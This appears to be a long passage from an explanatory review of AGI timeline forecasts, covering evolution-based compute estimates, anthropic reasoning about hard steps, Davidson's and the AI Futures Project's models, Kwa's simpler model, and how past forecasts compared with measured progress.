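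Meanderingmoose assumes one calculation per second for each atom and arrives at 10⁷⁰ calculations, but the arithmetic is wrong. The inputs are 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and 10¹⁶ seconds. Their product is 10⁶⁰, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt use. That is still 10¹⁹ times Cotra's total and far more than any foreseeable computer could perform.

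An environment of intermediate detail may be enough. If engineers used as much computing power to simulate the environment as to simulate the neurons, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra 10²⁵ FLOP/s would provide 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-meter plot, about as much as a modest video game graphics card. That could support quite a detailed world. But if the engineers had to simulate separate surroundings for each of 10²¹ worms, each worm would get only 10⁴ FLOP/s.

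Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an exact copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, without also selecting for fast reflexes or excellent eyesight, and AI programs already learn in simple worlds such as games and mathematical proofs. Evolving robots in the real world would remove the need for a simulation but could take millions of years, because each generation would have to live and die in real time.

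Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to find a ceiling that covers bodies and environments as well as brains. They describe calculating how much computation all the sunlight the Earth has received could have powered at the efficiency of a human brain or body. They report 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, but the method they describe gives a much higher ceiling. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so the ceiling should be nearly 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about 3 million times Cotra's total. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think her figure is too high.

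Forecasters often treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that this much computation has already produced human intelligence once. The bound holds only if an environment that takes fairly little computation to run is good enough for intelligence to develop. Cotra put the chance that this much computation falls short at 10 percent. She thought 25 percent was also reasonable, but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50.

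The bound also assumes that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence again. If evolution on Earth was extremely lucky, engineers might have to simulate many planets before intelligence appeared on one. Ege Erdil suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude to account for this, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence isn't very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to show why we can't infer this from the fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet we have been able to study closely. In the first, simple and easily discovered designs lead step by step from the first nervous systems to human minds, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the second, good designs are so rare that intelligence appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰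 planets with life.

Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which we probably wouldn't find in bats and dolphins if it were extremely hard to evolve. We would find human intelligence on Earth however hard it was to evolve.

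Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all actual observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's own existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

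- **With SSA**, heads and tails are equally likely until you see your number. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 percent of people are. Your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of about 99 percent.
- **With SIA**, tails starts out 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people who could be you. Your room number then favors heads by the same factor, which leaves the two equally likely.

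SIA may look strange in this story, but it seems natural in another of Shulman's examples. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one number from the phone book if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If the show calls you, you should think tails is more likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is almost no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so we would observe this whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is overwhelming evidence for the easy scenario. That scenario contains roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as the hard one, and SIA favors it by the same factor. Even if biologists found evidence that favored the hard scenario by a trillion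 trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

Even SIA doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy as possible to evolve. It favors theories with many observers who see what we see, which is that intelligence took billions of years to appear on our planet and that there are no visible aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, fewer observers would see this. SIA therefore fits best with intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but slowly.

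Many people will distrust SIA because it reaches such a strong conclusion without any fossil evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. People who accept these consequences need little other evidence for the evolutionary argument's main assumption, but everyone else needs evidence that we wouldn't have been bound to find whether or not the assumption is true.

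### Abilities that evolved more than once

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. Because we exist, every ability human intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, but none of them had to evolve again in another lineage. If one did evolve again, it can't have been extraordinarily hard to evolve, at least from the point where that lineage split from ours.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools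 and appear to recognize themselves in mirrors. Complex learning and memory therefore evolved several times from very simple beginnings.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons not to conclude too much from this:

- The common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once and could have been very hard to evolve.
- It may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, for example, but all of them use proteins and genes that the animals inherited from a shared ancestor.
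- An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thinking, just as a chess program can't be extended to other kinds of thought.
- No other living species has reached the human level. That may be because the last stretch is hard, or because the first species to get there takes over the niche and prevents others from following.

Shulman concludes that probably either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a simple worm, there is a hard step between crows and people, or the worm's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to build on. The last possibility would be the least worrying for AI developers, because they can study animals' nervous systems and copy what makes them work.

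### What the timing of evolution suggests

When intelligence appeared is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that it had taken a large part of the time for which the sun would keep the Earth habitable. He considered three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve on a planet like ours:

- If it takes much less time than the planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
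- If it takes about the same time, that is a strange coincidence, because evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection.
- If it takes much longer, intelligence usually fails to evolve before time runs out, and on the few planets where it does evolve it tends to appear late, as it did here.

Carter proposed that human evolution had depended on one or two "hard steps", events so unlikely that each would normally take longer than the time available on Earth.

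Hanson explains the mathematics with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, each of the three hardest locks takes about the same time on average, roughly 15 to 20 minutes, because nobody who spent much longer on one could have finished. The average would be similar even for a lock that normally took a million years. The time left over at the end also averages about as long as each hard lock takes.

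In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. People appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion years left. Among the planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears at least that early is therefore 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Share of planets with intelligence at least as early as Earth's |
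|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

A history with dozens of hard steps is very unlikely, and Shulman puts the number between zero and seven. But the table doesn't show how hard each step was. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the timing about as well as one that succeeds on one planet in a hundred. This evidence therefore doesn't rule out Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario.

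The model is more informative about where the difficulty could be. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, so it is very unlikely that two of them happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman thinks the same probably holds for the whole period since the first primates. If the hard steps came earlier still, AI might advance from the level of a mouse to that of a person with little warning. Some early steps, such as the evolution of multicellular life, wouldn't matter to AI developers because computers don't depend on them.

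The timing can't reveal one kind of difficulty. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but only one type in a million can develop into a human brain, and whichever type appears first takes over. Nearly every planet would then get stuck with the wrong type, and the few that got the right one would have no long delay in their history. AI developers could get stuck similarly if they settled on a design that couldn't reach human level, though Shulman and Bostrom note that people are better than evolution at abandoning one approach for another.

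### Whether there were any hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether hard steps are needed to explain the Earth's history. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. They are also spaced as the model predicts, an average of 0.84 billion years apart, with the longest gaps only two or three times as long as the shortest.

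Mills and colleagues argue that an event can look unique without being improbable, because other examples may have died out without a trace. For instance, the complex cells that gave rise to plants turned a photosynthetic bacterium into a working part of themselves more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought no other complex cells had done this, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar only about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.

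The first success can also prevent a second. Early photosynthesizers may have crowded out any later competitors. They also filled the air with oxygen, which would have stopped life from starting again by destroying the conditions in which it began.

If the steps weren't improbable, something else has to explain why people took so long to appear. Mills and colleagues suggest that we couldn't have evolved until the planet changed. Animals like us need plenty of oxygen, for example, and it took billions of years to build up. In that case, each step may have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. If they are right, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

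In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed only until the environment was right, but he thinks a history with no hard steps would leave too much unexplained. The gaps between the steps are similar in length to one another and to the billion or so years the Earth will stay habitable. We would expect this pattern if the steps were hard, but otherwise it seems a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilizations if intelligence evolves so readily. Something would have to stop nearly all of them from becoming visible, perhaps at a point we haven't reached yet.

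Much of this dispute matters little for AI, because four of the five candidates came before the first brains, and AI developers can skip them. Hard steps that came before neurons don't add to Cotra's total either, since her calculation starts with the first nervous systems. The last candidate, human intelligence, matters most, but the case for calling it a hard step is fairly weak. Mills and colleagues note that other animals show at least the beginnings of nearly every ability behind human technology, including tool use, communication and learning from earlier generations.

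They also suggest that human-level intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our species then eliminated its competitors. Neanderthals are the obvious example, but most of their brains' evolution happened in ancestors they shared with us, so they are much weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve than an octopus with human abilities would be.

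## Models that combine measured abilities with computing trends

Estimates based on brains and evolution leave the computation needed for AGI uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but forecasters can measure how fast computing power and algorithms are improving. Recent models keep these measured trends and estimate the computation needed from what AI systems can already do. They express it in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. For example, if algorithms are ten times as efficient as they were in the reference year 2020, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

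Suppose the time horizon of AI systems has doubled three times for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and a forecaster thinks AGI needs a horizon nine doublings longer than today's. AGI would need a thousand times as much effective compute as today's systems. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes three years. If growth falls to half an order of magnitude a year after the first year, it takes five. Extending the time horizon by date alone would miss this slowdown, but the forecaster still needs the time-horizon data to estimate how much compute is enough.

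The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares this approach with the alternatives. The group gives little weight to expert surveys, because experts disagree and most don't seem to have thought deeply about the question. It thinks arguments about what AI still lacks are essential, but finds it hard to weigh so many of them without a quantitative model.

Forecasters can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Leading companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and at 4.1-fold growth a year they would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The date depends heavily on which months of growth a forecaster extrapolates. Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP by early 2028 if its early 2026 growth continued, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Nobody knows what level of revenue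 would indicate AGI.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Cotra's model leaves out any help that AI gives researchers before it becomes transformative. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept her biological estimates of the compute requirement but added this help. He divided the economy's cognitive work into tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and defined AGI as AI that could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. His best guesses were:

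- AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
- AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks needs 10³² FLOP, or a ten-thousandth as much.
- Each doubling of all past spending on AI software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Each doubling for hardware research makes computation about 32 times cheaper.
- Investment surges once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of the tasks.

Automation then speeds up research. If AI takes over half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and finish it twice as fast. AI may also do far more of its half than people did, which raises output further, but the human half still limits the total. For an automated share *x*, Davidson estimates that research output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is 2 to 8 times at 50 percent automation and 4 to 64 times at 75 percent. Faster research increases effective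 compute, so AI can do more tasks, which speeds up research again.

Davidson estimated in several ways how long AI would take to get from 20 percent of tasks to all of them:

| Calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without automation (4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year) | 8 |
| Fuller model without automation | 12 |
| Fuller model with automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

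Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave for the same compute requirements. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the date moved to 2033. Later recalculations with newer data also gave earlier dates.

He had only weak evidence for the gap between 20 percent and 100 percent. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggested about two orders of magnitude. He settled on four but thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, called such arguments "hand-wavy considerations".

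Davidson's shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a historical reason to expect a wide gap. Most workers farmed in 1700, and people may since have automated more than 80 percent of that era's cognitive tasks using methods that are far from able to automate the rest. AI could similarly take over a fifth of today's tasks without being close to AGI.

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap brings AGI closer, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. In Davidson's simulations, shortening the time between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do 100 percent by two years delays AGI by three years. Someone who thinks the last tasks will be exceptionally hard therefore has to raise the total requirement as well as the gap to get a later date.

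The target amount of computing power still comes from Cotra's biological anchors, so a forecaster who rejects those anchors has no reason to believe the 2043 date, even if they accept everything Davidson says about automation.

### Using time horizons to set the target

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaces the biological target with METR's results. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. More precisely, this AI could use 5 percent of an AI project's computing power to do as much coding as all the project's programmers do without AI. The forecast works as follows:

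1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon, at 80 percent success, that an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo initially chose three years of human work.
2. The forecaster extends the relationship between time horizon and effective compute to that length, which gives the effective compute required.
3. The model projects effective compute from the growth of computing power, research staff and algorithmic progress. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.
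4. As AI automates more coding, algorithms improve faster and effective compute grows more quickly. The gain is limited because good ideas become harder to find and researchers still need computing power for experiments.
5. The group repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

Once the Automated Coder exists, time horizon no longer affects the result. Progress then depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste and can do all the coding is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The milestone closest to AGI, which comes later, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

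The group says that corrections to its model changed its views more than the evidence that had arrived since April 2025. With median inputs, its earlier model put a similar coding milestone in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. About two years of the roughly five-year difference came from reducing the effect of early research automation. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of improving software, and a bug had inflated its estimate of how much early AI would help researchers.

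### Revisions in 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR's enlarged test and results for new models both pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

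Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, even though METR doesn't measure how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other ways to set the target. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

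The current uplift is uncertain enough to move that date by years. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers are right, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2030 with a current uplift of 1.04, or in the fall of 2027 with an uplift of 4.

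The doubling time is based partly on a comparison of two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, which gave values of 1.25 and then 4. But the first value was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from the difference in method.

The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from about 40 tests. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder.

 

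All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift values.

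Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 percent, which would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. After the August update, the medians and ranges were:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
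|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. The group hadn't been clear about this before, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The next revision came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher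 in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In the simulations that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Those simulations are weak evidence, because a model whose last prediction was badly wrong may match the new number for the wrong reasons, and the group hasn't firmly concluded what went wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They avoid some of the model's assumptions but still rely heavily on recent evidence from one company. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

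### How long a horizon is enough

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80 percent success would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The table shows how the required horizon changes a simple extrapolation from the eight-hour horizon estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The extrapolation leaves out any further acceleration from AI research.

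| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| 1 year | May 2029 | May 2030 |
| 3 years | November 2029 | January 2031 |
| 100 years | July 2031 | May 2033 |

The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He defines a system's horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would be better off hiring a person. By this definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but that doesn't determine when. With Kokotajlo's other inputs from December 2025, switching to an exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster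 doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

Recent data don't settle whether the trend is superexponential. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The shorter doubling times could be the start of a superexponential trend, but Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing them to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Companies couldn't keep expanding it at the same pace, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

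### A simpler model and the replies

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticized the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and depending too much on time horizons. Changing one number, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to pin that number down, and built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use it:

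Growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × ln(CS / E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of human research labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much labor. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly that share rises with more effective compute. The other parameters set the returns to labor and to computing power, and how quickly software gets harder to improve.

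Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is late 2032. The forecast depends on a guess about v, the parameter that sets how ability rises with computation. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. That increase would take 2.7 to 7.5 years at the growth rate Kwa assumes for January 2026, about 13-fold a year.

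Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. However, Kwa based the simpler model's inputs on educated guesses from other forecasting models and conversations, so some agreement was likely. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the simpler model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

The two models also differ on how far computing power can make up for a shortage of researchers. Lifland objected that under Kwa's formula, unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Kwa found this less implausible than Lifland did and thought it hardly affected the forecast dates, since the ratio of labor to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The AI Futures Project came to largely agree with Kwa about time horizons.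 In its August update, it said the method had "huge weaknesses" and gave the most weight to uplift, which Kwa had suggested measuring instead.

### From coding to everything else

Wiblin warns that coding is only part of AI research, and that staff at AI companies spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over. Automation of messier, longer tasks could lag behind that of coding by many years. The AI Futures Model partly accounts for this by treating research taste separately. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November results suggest that models are weaker at research that is harder to check.

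The step from AI research to other work is even less certain, and the group calls its conversion "very rough". It considers an AI to match top experts if the AI could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. METR's software tasks provide little direct evidence about most of those jobs.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he intuitively favored an earlier date, and widened the range in both directions. In August 2026, Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent.

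Lifland had a good reason for adding time. The group's earlier model had given a median of December 2028 for its coding milestone, but he had chosen 2030, and by late 2025 he thought his date looked better. He added time again in August 2026 for the same reasons. By November, the clearest mistake the group had found in its model was underestimating how much AI was already speeding up research.

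## How the forecasts have turned out

A forecast of when AGI will arrive usually combines a claim about how fast AI will progress with a claim about how far it has to go. After a year or two, anyone can check the first claim against test scores, revenue or computing power, but the second can't be checked until people agree that AGI has arrived, and they don't yet. A forecaster can therefore be right about progress for years and still have the wrong date for AGI, or get the date right because errors in the two claims cancelled out.

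### How fast effective compute grew

Cotra's Bio Anchors report uses different numbers for the two claims, so the first can be checked without the second. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but didn't allow for companies training each model for longer. Their biggest mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when efficiency rose by about 200 percent a year.

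According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. He says their estimates put AGI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond the AI of 2020. At the expected rate, covering that distance would take 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, which would put AGI in 2042, counting from GPT-3's release in 2020. At the observed rate, it would take 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years, which would put AGI in 2032.

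The figure of 3.6 may be a mistake, because the review gives the same number for the observed growth in physical computing alone. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), a report card on Davidson's model, puts the original forecast at about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
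|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (forecast, according to Crox) | 30.2 |
| 3.6-fold (forecast, according to Alexander) | 21.6 |
| 10.7-fold (observed, according to Alexander) | 11.7 |
| 12-fold (observed, according to Crox) | 11.1 |

Cotra's published median was 2050, thirty years from 2020, so the lower forecast is probably the right one, which would mean her error about growth was larger than it appears in the review. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error by Alexander's figures and a little over half by Crox's.

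Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress covered image classifiers, and its figure comes to only 68 percent a year. She deliberately assumed a slower rate, but the main problem was that progress on the most advanced AI was much faster than progress on those classifiers. As Alexander explains, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, depending on whether researchers have already made the easy improvements.

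### Why a corrected date of 2030 doesn't confirm the anchor

Alexander also writes that when Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI, which matches current opinion. That leaves out a step. Crox made two changes to the model, and the growth rates alone don't get to 2030:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
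| Measured growth in computing and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios that use both changes, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035.

Crox estimated that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then extrapolated using Davidson's estimate of the gap between slight and full automation. This lowered the estimated computation needed for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He admits that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to base on data, and he considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible.

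Crox got the 2030 date by replacing the biological anchor with a judgement about how useful AI already is, so the date can't confirm the anchor. People's opinions about when AGI will arrive depend on much the same judgement, so it isn't surprising that they agree with Crox's date.

Even a date that came from the growth rates alone would be weak evidence, because very different anchors give similar dates when effective compute grows this fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year from 2020, AGI arrives in 2029 if it needs nine orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, in 2032 if it needs twelve and in 2035 if it needs fifteen. The lowest and highest of those requirements differ by a factor of a million, but all three dates would look reasonable to many forecasters today. If AGI arrives in 2028, after about eight orders of magnitude of growth, the twelve-order estimate will have been about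 10,000 times too high, but its date will have been only four years late.

Alexander reports that removing every anchor from Cotra's model except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this is due to good design or luck.

Some of Crox's own forecasts can now be checked. In his aggressive scenario, AI would score close to full marks on FrontierMath's first three tiers by around the end of 2025, but it scored about 40 percent. In his central scenario, AI would barely speed up progress in 2026 and 2027. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the central scenario was too slow.

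### Test scores and revenue

Forecasters who rely on judgement have mostly made the same kind of mistake as Cotra and Davidson. Todd scored forecasts made over the 18 months to October 2026, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
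| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

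Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who expected these leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who treats the first step as a gain of two points rather than a doubling will expect a system at 10 percent to reach only 12 next.

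All these forecasts cover the same short period, so their six failures are largely not independent. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, nearly every forecast will be too low, and these results don't show how well the same people would forecast during a slowdown. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. His own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

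Forecasts for 2025 alone were considerably better. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that forecasters expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, but the best system reached only 81. Their own *AI 2027* scenario had also overestimated progress on that test, predicting 85 percent by mid-2025, when the actual score was 74.5.

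Forecasters have long underestimated AI's test scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, reports that experts in 2021 expected far too little progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Forecasters also underestimated progress in a follow-up contest for 2023. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks too, but had overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Since then, revenue has become one of the measures forecasters most often underestimate.

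### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

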